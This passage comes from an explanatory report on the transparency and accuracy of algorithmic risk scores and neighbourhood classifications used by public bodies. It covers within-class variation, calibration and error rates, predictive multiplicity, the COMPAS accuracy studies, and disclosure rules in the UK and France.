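All six participants already knew that areas within a class vary, but they were surprised by how much. Most had not seen the similarity figures before. "Although data are open, OAC has always been a black box to me," one said. Another thought people needed to "shatter the illusion that categories are the same". One participant, who grew up in Cambridge, found that small clusters of poorly fitting areas there matched the student accommodation. The council's analysts wanted to use the software for routine checks and to help build a version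 of the OAC for their county, where about half the population fell into "Prospering Suburbs".

The study had only six participants, four of whom worked in the same office, and the interviewers had built the software. It does not show that anyone made better decisions afterwards. But it suggests that publishing a file of distances may achieve little on its own, since even keen users may not look at it until someone turns it into a picture.

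The participants also worried that showing the graphics to inexperienced users could undermine confidence in the OAC. This seems a poor reason to withhold the figures, because users should have less confidence in the classes wherever they fit badly. A simpler display may be enough for most people. *Mapping Geodemographic Classification Uncertainty* (2014) presents an online map of the 2011 edition that uses textures and hatching to show how well each area fits its class.

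### From a neighbourhood to a person

Distances measure how far areas are from their class average, but each area's figures are also averages, taken over about 300 people. An area that matches its class average exactly may still contain students, pensioners and young families.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's traits from the average of the area where they live. The inference can be wrong even when the pattern between areas is strong. Suppose that in one area 20 of 100 residents rent their homes and 5 are in debt, while in another 60 of 100 rent and 15 are in debt. The area with more renters has more people in debt, but the figures would be the same if all 20 people in debt across the two areas were homeowners.

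It can be reasonable to use an area's average to make an estimate about one resident. If 60% of residents rent and an official knows nothing else about a resident, 60% is a sensible estimate of the chance that this person rents. The official would be wrong to assume that the person rents, or to keep using the estimate when a better record is available.

Class names encourage people to assume that everyone in a class is alike. Vickers and colleagues say that many people look only at the name of a class. They still wanted names, and thought the public would understand that they were approximate. Len Cook, the head of National Statistics at the time, opposed them because residents might feel insulted, so the official 2001 edition used only codes and referred users elsewhere for the names.

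In *The diversity of diversity*, Voas and Williamson (2001) examined two classification systems using 1991 census data for districts, wards and enumeration districts (the small areas of that census) in England and Wales. Small areas differed from each other in so many ways that a few dimensions could not describe any of them fully, and much of the diversity remained within the classes. They concluded that a classification made for a particular task has advantages over a general one. A general classification can still be useful for comparing areas, but their finding is a good reason to doubt any public body that uses a general-purpose neighbourhood type to judge suspects, as Durham Constabulary did with Mosaic.

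### What happens to people in a "high-risk" band

A forecast needs a different check, which is to wait and see what happens. Suppose a police force scores 10,000 people, and a two-year follow-up gives these results:

| Band | People | Reoffended | Men who reoffended | Women who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 300 (5%) | 180 of 3,000 (6%) | 120 of 3,000 (4%) |
| Medium | 3,000 | 450 (15%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
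| High | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 270 of 750 (36%) | 30 of 250 (12%) |

The score is informative, because people in the high band reoffended six times as often as people in the low band. But the words "high risk" don't convey that 70% of the people in the high band did not reoffend, or that 750 of the 1,050 people who did came from the low and medium bands. An officer who watched only the high band would miss most of the people who reoffended.

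A score is calibrated if outcomes match its forecasts, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to reoffend. If the force had forecast 5%, 15% and 30% for its three bands, the score would be perfectly calibrated overall. But calibration alone does not make a score useful. Giving all 10,000 people the average risk of 10.5% would also be perfectly calibrated, but would not help anyone choose between them.

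A score can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for one group. Only 12% of women in the high band reoffended, compared with 18% of men in the medium band. The force would be treating these women as far more dangerous than they were.

Error rates can give the opposite result. Among people who did not reoffend, the false positive rate is the share whom the score had placed in the high band. It is 480 of 4,940 for men, or 9.7%, and 220 of 4,010 for women, or 5.5%. By this measure the score is harsher on men. If the force corrected the women's forecasts, most of the women in the high band would move to a lower band, and the gap in false positive rates would grow. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates. People disagree about which matters more, and they need both figures to debate it.

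Figures like these can mislead even if the arithmetic is right. Police records count only the offences that police find out about, so a group they watch closely will appear to reoffend more. Decisions based on the score can also change the outcome. If the force locks up everyone in the high band, hardly any of them will reoffend, and the score will look wrong even if it was right. A public body should therefore say what it counted as the outcome and what it did to the people in each band.

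### How sure is the band's rate?

A band's rate is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of people. A common way to calculate the margin is Wilson's formula. If a share p of n people reoffended, the range is:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this gives a 95% range, meaning that about 95% of ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. For an observed rate of 30%, the range is 15–52% with 20 people, 24–37% with 200 and 28–32% with 2,000.

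The psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, defended their use of this formula to judge tests that forecast violence. They had applied it to the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a 12-item test whose developers followed up patients released from a secure hospital in Ontario. The top category contained only nine people. All nine were violent again within ten years, which gives a range of 70–100%. The psychologists also examined the Static-99, a ten-item test for sexual violence. In its development data, 13% of the people who scored 0 reoffended, but only 7% of those who scored 1. The ranges overlap, so the lower rate at the higher score may be due to chance.

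On this evidence they argued that the VRAG's nine categories show only about three distinct levels of risk, and the Static-99's seven only two. Their rule was a little too strict, because two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. But the figures are useful to anyone deciding whether to treat people in category 6 differently from those in category 5.

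Wilson's range accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for differences between groups such as patients in Ontario and prisoners in Birmingham. A public body scoring those prisoners would have to check their rate itself.

### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

Hart, Michie and Cooke argued, more controversially, that a rate makes sense for a group but not for one person, who will either be violent or not. They compared this to an election poll. If 54% of 500 voters support a candidate, the candidate will probably win, but nobody can be confident about how a randomly chosen voter will vote. To measure the uncertainty for one person, they put n = 1 into Wilson's formula. For the VRAG's seventh category, where 55% had been violent, the range was 44–66% for the group but 7–96% for one person. Because the ranges for individuals were so wide and overlapped so much, they thought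 the results meant almost nothing for a single case.

In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) rejected these arguments as "seriously mistaken in many particulars" and thought the arguments should play no role in discussions of violence risk. They added that the same arguments would seem to apply to statistical risk prediction quite broadly. If the arguments were sound, they would count against forecasts in medicine and insurance too.

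One of Hart and his co-authors' own examples shows what is wrong with the calculation. A dealer draws one card from an ordinary pack, and the player wins unless it is a diamond. The chance of winning is exactly 75%, because 39 of the 52 cards win. With n = 1, however, Wilson's formula gives a range of 12–99%, even though the player is unsure only about the result, not the chance. The formula measures how well a sample pins down an unknown rate, and a sample of one person can only have a rate of 0% or 100%, not 55% or 75%.

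Hart and Cooke later followed up 90 male sex offenders and built a new test using logistic regression, the method behind the Austrian employment score. The scores predicted reoffending moderately well across the group, but the margins of error for groups were substantial, and Hart and Cooke again considered the individual estimates too imprecise. A sample of 90 would produce wide margins for almost any test, so this is weak evidence against tests built on much larger samples.

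Imrey and Dawid make the stronger technical argument. A well-measured rate of 30% is a reasonable estimate of risk for someone when an official knows only their score. But people with the same score may have very different risks, which is a better reason for caution about individuals than the one Hart and his colleagues gave. A band of 1,000 people who each have a 30% chance of reoffending would have a rate of about 30%, and so would a band in which 300 people are certain to reoffend and 700 are certain not to. Following up both bands would not show which was which. To find out how mixed a band is, researchers have to split it by something the score missed or misused. In the police example, the high band had an overall rate of 30%, but splitting it by sex gave rates of 36% and 12%.

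An official who knows something relevant that the score omits therefore has good reason to depart from the band's rate. This does not justify preferring unaided judgement in general. Hart and his co-authors accepted that unaided judgement is also seriously limited at predicting violence.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A person's score can also depend on which of several good models the developers happened to choose. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls this problem *predictive multiplicity* and distinguishes it from a milder one, in which two models give everyone the same answer but differ in which variables matter.

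The definition in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) has two conditions. Write R for a model's error rate, h₀ for the best model and h for a rival. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if some rival meets both:

R(h) − R(h₀) ≤ ε, and h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) for at least one person i

Here xᵢ is the data about person i, and ε is the loss of accuracy that the developers would accept, such as one percentage point. One person is enough to satisfy the second condition, so it is more useful to know how many people are affected. Researchers measure this in two ways. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose answer would change if the developers switched to a single rival. *Ambiguity* is the share whose answer would change under at least one of the rivals.

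Suppose the best model makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 benefit claims, and three other models make no more than 210 each. These models give a different answer from the best model on 50, 60 and 80 claims. Discrepancy, the largest share of claims on which any one of them differs from the best model, is 8%. If some of the disputed claims overlap, so that there are 150 in total, ambiguity, the share on which at least one model differs, is 15%. For those 150 people, the evidence hardly favours one answer over the other, but each claimant sees only the answer from the model the developers picked.

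Two models can estimate very different risks for the same person even when their yes-or-no answers agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models classify everyone identically, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. With a threshold of 50%, the difference has no effect. If a public body took action from 30%, it would act on that person's case under the second model but not the first.

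The same problem appears in a milder form in the two versions of the Austrian employment service's short-term equation. The man in the earlier example stayed in the high group under both, but someone just above the threshold in the short version could easily have dropped into the middle group in the long one. That person could not have known this from the published coefficients of only one version.

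Neither the person being scored nor the official who acts on the score can tell from it alone whether other good models would give a similar score. Any system has borderline cases, and a public body has to pick some model. But if it knows which cases depend on that choice, it can send them to a human or average the scores from several models.

To measure this, developers have to decide how much accuracy they would give up and how large a difference counts as a conflict, then search properly for rival models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* uses an exact search over all models of a given type, and warns that common shortcuts can make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. An exact search is unlikely to be practical for a large language model, but its users could at least reword the prompt or change the model version, keep the variants that do equally well on test cases,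 and count how many people get different answers.

### The table to publish

The OAC's builders could publish distances for every area because the data describe areas, not individual people. A police force could not publish a row for each suspect, but it could publish the spread within each band and tell people privately how typical their own case was. It would also need to add outcomes.

A public body can produce many of these figures without the vendor's help. If it knows each person's band and what later happened, it can calculate the rates, the ranges and the results for each group, even if it cannot see how the model works. To calculate the spread of characteristics, it needs only the case records. Comparing the model with rival models is harder because it requires the training data, or at least a way to run alternatives. Whether a vendor can keep any of these figures secret is a legal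 question.

For the police force in the example, the table might look like the one below. The last two columns are also invented. The force would add its false positive rates (9.7% for men and 5.5% for women), the follow-up dates, how it defined reoffending, what it did to people in each band and how it chose the rival models.

| Band | People | Forecast | Reoffended (95% range) | Men; women | Past arrests, 10th to 90th percentile | In a different band under at least one rival model |
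|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 5% | 5% (4–6%) | 6%; 4% | 0 to 2 | 4% |
| Medium | 3,000 | 15% | 15% (14–16%) | 18%; 9% | 1 to 6 | 21% |
| High | 1,000 | 30% | 30% (27–33%) | 36%; 12% | 3 to 19 | 18% |

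## Are secret scores more accurate than open ones?

If public bodies published outcome tables like this one, anyone could compare a vendor's score with an open one. Few people have made such comparisons, so there is little evidence on whether public bodies would get worse scores if they had to publish them.

Publishing a model's formula does not change its predictions, so the model stays as accurate as before unless people change their behaviour to game it. Secrecy can help accuracy only indirectly. A vendor may spend more on a product that rivals cannot copy, and some data owners license their data only to firms that will not pass it on.

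Complexity can make a score more accurate, because a complex model may find patterns that a simple one misses. Comparing a secret complex model with an open simple one therefore does not show whether secrecy or complexity caused a difference in accuracy.

### Neighbourhood classifications

A classification discriminates well if its classes differ a lot in whatever the user wants to predict. The Office for National Statistics asked users about this in 2012, before the new edition of the OAC. Gale and colleagues, in their summary of the responses, list "better discrimination" compared with commercial products, especially in London and rural areas. Users may have been requesting this or saying they already had it. It was probably a request, because the same list includes "better promotion" of the new classification, which was clearly a request.

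Brunsdon, Longley and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting participation in higher education*, tested how well the 2001 OAC and Mosaic predicted the number of 18- and 19-year-olds in each area who were at university. They calculated the participation rate for each class from 90% of the areas, used it to predict the number of students in the other 10%, and measured the average error. For comparison, they also predicted the number from the national average alone. The last column below is calculated from their errors.

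| Method | Average error (students per area) | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| *By output area* | | |
| National average | 0.678 | |
| OAC, 7 classes | 0.626 | 7.7% |
| OAC, 52 classes | 0.612 | 9.7% |
| Regression on six census variables | 0.594 | 12.4% |
| *By postcode* | | |
| National average | 0.116 | |
| Mosaic, 11 classes | 0.111 | 4.3% |
| Mosaic, 61 classes | 0.109 | 6.0% |

Mosaic's absolute errors are smaller only because a postcode contains fewer students than an output area. Percentage errors are a fairer comparison, and they favour the OAC, but Mosaic was at a disadvantage because the census does not give the number of 18- and 19-year-olds in each postcode, so the researchers had to estimate it from the number of addresses. The study therefore doesn't show that the OAC is better than Mosaic, but it also doesn't support the idea that Mosaic, the commercial product, is better.

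The regression did best, using only population density, two age variables, home ownership, unemployment and education. Compared with the 52-class OAC, it cut the error from 0.553 to 0.491 in "Multicultural" areas but raised it from 0.438 to 0.516 in "City Living". Brunsdon and colleagues had chosen the regression's variables after seeing how the classifications performed. They considered the gain marginal and preferred the classes for many users, since a participation rate for each class is easier to explain than a regression.

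*The use and further development of OAC* (Callingham, 2006), a set of slides arguing for the OAC, reports a closer result. University College London scored each system by how far its classes departed from the average. Mosaic's 61 types scored 40.7 and the OAC's 52 subgroups scored 39.9. With fewer classes, the OAC scored higher, at 29.7 for its seven supergroups against 28.2 for Mosaic's 11 groups.

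Callingham thought the number of classes explained almost all of the difference. He had tested two commercial systems on 14 kinds of restaurant and found that discrimination, meaning how well a system separates customers from everyone else, rose nearly in a straight line with the number of classes. That line had only four points, so "almost all" is too strong. But a finer classification has an advantage in such tests, whatever data it uses. When Callingham split the OAC into 260 classes and then 10,400, a measure of its discrimination rose from 48% to 53% and then 62%. The last figure is doubtful because his data covered only 44% of the 10,400 classes.

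The same problem affects studies that compare Mosaic with official measures of poverty. *The distribution of lung cancer across sectors of society* found that lung cancer rates varied more between Mosaic's groups and types than between fifths of the population ranked by the Townsend index, a measure of deprivation. Mosaic divides people far more finely than five bands. The types with the highest rates also consisted mostly of older people, and the Townsend index does not measure age. The result shows that Mosaic can be useful in health research, but it does not show that Mosaic's private data is the reason.

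### What the private data adds

Commercial classifications have better data in some respects. They work with postcodes, which contain about 15 households on average, while a census output area has around 150. CACI's *Acorn Technical Guide* (2023) illustrates the difference with an output area where a street of retirement housing lies next to the detached houses of wealthy couples. The census figures merge the two, but CACI can separate them because it keeps a list of more than 8,000 housing developments for older people.

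The data is also newer, because CACI updates Acorn every year while the census takes place every ten years. CACI uses more than 20 other sources to fill gaps left by holding the 2021 census during the Covid-19 pandemic. Private data can also cover subjects the census does not ask about, such as income. Singleton's *Evaluating geodemographic performance* found that income data informed some of Mosaic's groups but was absent from the OAC.

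In 2023 CACI also changed its method. A deep neural network now reduces each postcode's many characteristics to a smaller set of numbers, and an ordinary clustering program groups the postcodes by those numbers. CACI, which sells the classification, says this gives "a level of discrimination not previously attainable". Sleight's *How your Neighbourhood is Classified for Targeted Marketing* collected similar statements from the makers of several classifications in 2014, and none of the statements included an accuracy figure.

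The UK House Price Index uses Acorn to account for the kind of neighbourhood a house is in. *Acorn consumer classification (CACI)*, a government quality review updated in 2023, ranks Acorn third of six variables in explaining prices, after floor area and property type, but does not test whether the OAC would do as well. The review also found that, despite Acorn's annual updates, statisticians could match only 40% of sales of new homes to an Acorn class, compared with 99% of sales of existing homes, because Acorn did not yet contain the new homes' postcodes.

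Openness could make scores less accurate. Singleton (2014) points out in *Cities and Context* that a fully open classification can use only data that its builders may redistribute. If the law required every public body to publish all the data behind its scores, some could no longer use a vendor's more detailed sources. A requirement to name the variables would not have this effect, since CACI can say that it uses house prices without publishing its house-price file. Singleton and Longley (2019), in *Data infrastructure requirements for new geodemographic classifications*, tried a similar compromise for London's workplaces. They mixed open and other data but kept the method open enough for other researchers to examine.

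The private sources also supply only part of the data in these products. According to *Socioeconomic variations in access to smoking cessation interventions in UK primary care*, an earlier version of Mosaic took 54% of its data from the census. CACI dropped the census from Acorn in 2013 but has since brought it back as one of the two main sources.

Some of the OAC's weaknesses come from its national scope. Otley (2021), in *Generating a Leeds specific open geodemographic classification*, found that the 2011 edition missed patterns particular to Leeds. Her remedy was an open, local classification for the public sector.

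### COMPAS against two variables

In criminal justice, researchers have compared secret and open scores on the same people. These tests used older tools and provide little evidence about current AI, but they greatly influenced the debate.

COMPAS is a family of scores that American courts and probation services have used to estimate whether a person will offend again. The vendor, Northpointe, now called Equivant, kept the weights secret, and in the Loomis case of 2016 Wisconsin's highest court still let judges consider the score. The structure is not very complex. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum:

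score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(problems with education and work) + w₅(history of breaking conditions)

The guide lists the five inputs but not their weights, w₁ to w₅. COMPAS is therefore mostly secret rather than complex, since a clerk could work out the final sum if Northpointe published the weights.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and later arrests for defendants in Broward County, Florida. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used this data on 7,214 defendants to compare COMPAS with simpler models. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a forecast of a new arrest within two years. They trained their own models on 80% of the defendants and tested the models on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits.

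| Model | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression, seven variables | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression, age and number of past convictions | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine (a more flexible model), seven variables | 65.2% |

The differences are too small to rank the models, and none of them did very well. About 45% of the defendants in the data had a new arrest, so predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right about 55% of the time.

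Equivant replied that COMPAS used six variables to predict risk, not 137 as Dressel and Farid had suggested, and that the rest of its questionnaire was for assessing needs, such as treatment for addiction. The company also said that the study confirmed COMPAS's accuracy, because its AUC was about 0.70, which the company called an accepted standard for such tools. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, and random scores would give 0.5.

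Equivant's first point is a fair correction, but it weakens the case for secrecy. If the risk score has only six inputs, it is less surprising that two of them predict as well as all six, and harder to see what accuracy the public would lose by switching to an open formula.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Dressel and Farid trained their models on Broward defendants, while Northpointe had built COMPAS on people from elsewhere, which gave the simple models an advantage. The economist Matias Barenstein showed in 2019 that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in the data, and that the true two-year reoffending rate was about 36%. Correcting the data would change the percentages in the table, though the mistake gives no particular reason to think that COMPAS would be much more accurate than the simple models.

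### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further than Dressel and Farid. Her group wrote a program that searches for the best short list of rules for a given set of data. For Broward County, one such list predicted a new arrest if the defendant was:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences
- any age with more than three past offences.

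It predicted no new arrest for everyone else and was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check the result in a few seconds.

In a 2019 article, Rudin argued that public bodies should use models like this for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model of how it behaves. This second model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, it could replace it. Rudin also argued that accurate simple models are likely to exist in many cases, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, as in the cases of predictive multiplicity described above, at least one of them is probably simple.

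This argument is about likelihood and does not guarantee a good simple model for every problem. Rudin acknowledged that finding one can also take more work, because developers have to choose meaningful variables and may face a hard search. Reoffending is also a favourable example for simple models. Much of what decides whether someone is arrested again, such as losing a job next year, is not in the data, so a more complex model can improve the predictions only a little.

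Rudin's argument is about complexity, but it is also relevant to secrecy. A vendor can charge for a secret formula much more easily than for three rules that fit on a card, so its interest in selling a complicated product is no evidence that the customer needs one.

### A published points table

The Public Safety Assessment shows that an open score can work on a large scale. The philanthropic organisation now called Arnold Ventures funded it to help American judges decide whom to release before trial. Its developers used about 750,000 past cases and published all nine factors and their points. The score has three parts, and the one for a new arrest uses these points:

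| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Past conviction for a misdemeanour (a lesser crime) | 1 |
| Past conviction for a felony (a serious crime) | 1 |
| Past violent convictions: one or two; three or more | 1; 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years: one; two or more | 1; 2 |
| Past prison or jail sentence | 2 |

A man of 21 with a pending charge, a misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed court date has 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points. A second table converts this to 5 on a scale of 1 to 6.

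Matthew DeMichele and colleagues tested the assessment on about 165,000 cases in Kentucky and found AUCs of around 0.65. This can't be fairly compared with the 0.70 for COMPAS in Florida, because the people were different and the Kentucky study counted only what happened before trial, while the Florida data followed people for two years. To find out whether COMPAS is more accurate, researchers would have to score the same defendants with both tools.

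### Newer models for tables of data

Most scores that public bodies use on people rely on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each variable. Boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, have for years been the usual choice for high accuracy on such data. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) describes them as the main baseline. A large set of boosted trees is hard to read, as is Durham's random forest.

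Recent tests suggest that readable models can be nearly as accurate as less readable ones. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can see on a graph how the score changes with age, for example. The researchers concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on this kind of data.

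The newest alternatives to boosted trees are tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies past cases with known outcomes and a new case, and the network predicts the new outcome without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 85–88% for these models, against 83–86% for boosted trees. A gain of two percentage points would be worth having, since it would mean 2,000 fewer mistakes a year for a public body that handled 100,000 cases annually.

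But this gain comes from a better model, not from secrecy. TabPFN's weights are available to download, and the leading programs for boosted trees are open source. A public body could use either and publish everything except the personal data. It would still have trouble explaining the results, because the models are complex.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, offer a partial solution. They replaced the last step of these networks with a weighted average of past outcomes:

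forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is 1 if a past case had the outcome and 0 if it did not. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for cases the network treats as more similar. If a forecast relies on three past benefit claims with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third were fraudulent, the estimated chance of fraud is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. An official can look up all three claims.

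The official can do this only if a few cases carry most of the weight. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of past cases that count. It is 2.8 in this example, but if 10,000 cases counted equally it would be 10,000, too many to check by hand. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as existing ones. However, it is still hard to follow how the network determines which cases are similar. An official could see that an earlier claim counted for half of the forecast without learning why the network rated the two claims as similar.

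### Text and images

The accuracy gap between simple and complex models is often much larger for images than for tables. A column in a table, such as age, has a meaning of its own, whereas the same pixel may be part of a face in one photograph and part of a wall in the next. In a well-known test, programs sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. A simple weighted sum of the pixel values gets about 40% right, while the best neural networks get more than 99%.

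For text, the accuracy gap between simple and complex models depends on the task. In 2012, Sida Wang and Christopher Manning correctly classified 91% of a set of film reviews as positive or negative with a model that used only single words and pairs of words. By 2019, neural language models had passed 96%, cutting the mistakes by more than half, but the simple model was already usable. Counting words helps much less when a program has to work out whether two statements in a 40-page case file contradict each other.

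A public body that needs to read documents can sometimes use a complex model only for the reading. For example, a language model could count the missed appointments in a file, and the body could convert that number into a score using a published points table. Staff could then check the count against the file, and the person being scored could check the points. This works only if the relevant facts can be recorded in a form. If the body wants the model's overall judgement of a long letter or a scan, using a points table instead could make the scores much less accurate, and the body would have to publish the model version, prompt and test results instead.

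## What must public bodies disclose already?

Two American states require public agencies to disclose the weights of one kind of score, which helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Canada and the Netherlands have much broader rules, which cover benefits, schools and tax. None of these broader rules expressly requires a public body to publish each variable with its weight, and none requires figures on how much people in the same class differ.

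The rules also differ in who sees the information. Published information is available to everyone. An explanation goes to one affected person and covers only their case. Confidential access lets a regulator, an auditor or a court examine a system without passing on the details. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, and its first three columns cover publication.

| | Variables | Weights | Within-class variation | Explanation to one person | Confidential access |
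|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: transparency standard and Data (Use and Access) Act | General types | No, only the type of model | No, the body picks its own performance measures | Notice of a fully automated decision, and its logic | Data protection regulator |
| France: administrative code | Within the "rules" of the main systems | Not expressly | No | Data, parameters and any weighting in that person's case | Courts |
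| EU: AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Short description of inputs | No | No, but some accuracy figures | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | Regulators, who can see the full technical file |
| Canada: federal directive | General description of criteria | Only through released source code | No, but a summary of an expert review for some systems | Criteria and principal factors | Auditors and investigators |
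| Netherlands: algorithm register | Voluntary description | Voluntary | Voluntary | Under EU data protection law | Regulators and the Court of Audit |
| Idaho: pretrial tools | Yes | Yes | As far as the validation records contain it | All calculations behind the defendant's own score | Hardly needed |
| California: pretrial tools | Yes | Yes | Outcomes and accuracy, not the spread of characteristics | No separate right | No separate rule |

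### United Kingdom

British public bodies describe their algorithms on a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and the government publishes the completed records online. Ministers made the form compulsory for central government in February 2024, but they did so by policy rather than by Act of Parliament, so a department that ignores the requirement breaks no law.

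The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers ministries, other departments such as the tax authority, and agencies that deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool, in pilot or in full use, that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people or organisations. A tool that only scores cases before an official decides can need a record, but a model that supports general policy usually does not. Some models are hard to classify, such as the police funding formula, which feeds into a decision about 43 named organisations but is also the sort of analytical model that the policy normally leaves out.

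The requirement does not cover councils or police forces, so Durham police's HART tool, which forecast reoffending, would not have needed a record. Some take part anyway. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) mentions Camden Council's RentSense tool, which picks out tenants falling behind on their rent. Police forces have taken part less. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a 2024 reply to an information request by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from the West Midlands.

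Each record has two tiers. The first is a description of a few sentences for the general public. The second names the team responsible and any supplier, explains what officials do with the result and how people can appeal, and gives technical details and risks. The technical part includes the model's version, which matters a good deal for language models. On the three disclosures, however, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for people filling in the form, is undemanding:

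- **Variables.** The body gives a general description of the types of variables. The guidance encourages it to list sensitive ones, such as sex or religion, and others that may stand in for them. If that is not feasible, it should at least state that it processes sensitive data.
- **Weights.** The minimum is the type of model, such as "random forest classifier".
- **Within-class variation.** The body chooses its own measures of performance. It should also describe any fairness tests it has done.

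The guidance includes a sample record for an invented council that uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. The data covers about 3,000 applicants, with around 40 attributes each, and the record names the seven sensitive ones. It also lists the algorithm's main objectives, such as giving children their preferred schools and keeping siblings together, and reports a fairness threshold, a "demographic parity" above 0.85 for sex and religion. If that figure is a ratio, as it often is, and 80% of boys get a preferred school, more than 68% of girls must too. Parents could not use this record to work out why one child got a place and another did not.

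According to the same guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. This makes the standard easy to comply with, but it also suggests that a record doesn't have to contain much.

Compliance was poor at first. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the form became compulsory, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the site in January 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that there were 125 by April 2026 and that the government met its target of publishing records for all the relevant tools in its departments by the end of 2025.

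This is real progress, but the target was easier to meet than it sounds because it covered only tools that the departments had themselves identified by March 2025, and it left out the agencies and other public bodies attached to them. Outsiders can count the records, but they can't tell how many tools should have one. Under the current wording in the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, a body can also meet the commitment by showing how it plans to publish a record.

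The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead gives rights to the person affected. Its rules on automated decisions, in force since February 2026, replaced the stricter Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. An organisation may now make most significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, though tighter limits apply if it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human review the case if they ask. People also keep an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but neither this nor the newer rights entitle them to a table of weights.

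Both rights apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. The Austrian job advisers interviewed each person and could overrule the score, so a British service that worked the same way could argue that neither right applied. The data protection regulator can still demand documents from such a service and make it pay for an expert report on its systems, but the regulator does not have to share its findings with the person who was scored.

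The Act does not make the transparency standard a legal requirement, and some scores are covered by neither. For example, a council may use a risk score for its tenants that a housing officer reads before acting. The council need not publish a record, because it is not part of central government. If the officer's involvement is meaningful, the council also need not explain the score's logic under the rules on automated decisions. A tenant can ask for a copy of her personal data, which may include the score, and anyone can make a freedom of information request. But she has to know that the score exists before she can ask about it.

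### France

French law gives an affected person more than the other national rules do. Since a law of 2016, any individual decision that an administration bases on an algorithm, wholly or partly, has to carry a notice that mentions the algorithm. The person can then ask for more. The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d’IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's public rights ombudsman, lists what the administration must provide, in a form the person can understand:

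- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
- the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to this person's case
- the operations that the system carried out.

*Les algorithmes publics*, data.gouv.fr's official guide for administrations, notes that companies and associations have the same rights as individuals. Unlike the British safeguards, these rights still apply when an official makes the final decision. However, they do not override certain legally protected secrets.

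The Austrian employment score shows the limits of the third item. Under the French rule, the woman in the earlier example could have asked for the numbers behind her 65%, checked the sum and found any mistake in her record. She would not have learned that a father with the same duties loses nothing, because the scoring rule for fathers does not apply to her case. To find that out, she would need to see a father's answer as well, or the whole equation would have to be published. A campaign group with enough volunteers could piece together most of the one-page table from their answers, but this would be slow.

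France also requires administrations with more than 50 full-time staff to publish online the rules that define their main algorithms, where these are the basis for individual decisions. Local authorities must also meet a threshold of 3,500 inhabitants. The word "rules" could cover a full set of weights or a couple of paragraphs. Anyone may also request the source code, because it counts as an administrative document.

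The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, added limits in a June 2018 decision. Parliament had just allowed administrations to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that a self-learning system might rewrite its own rules, and that the administration would then not know the basis for its decisions. They also said the rules would in effect be secret, although regulations have to be public.

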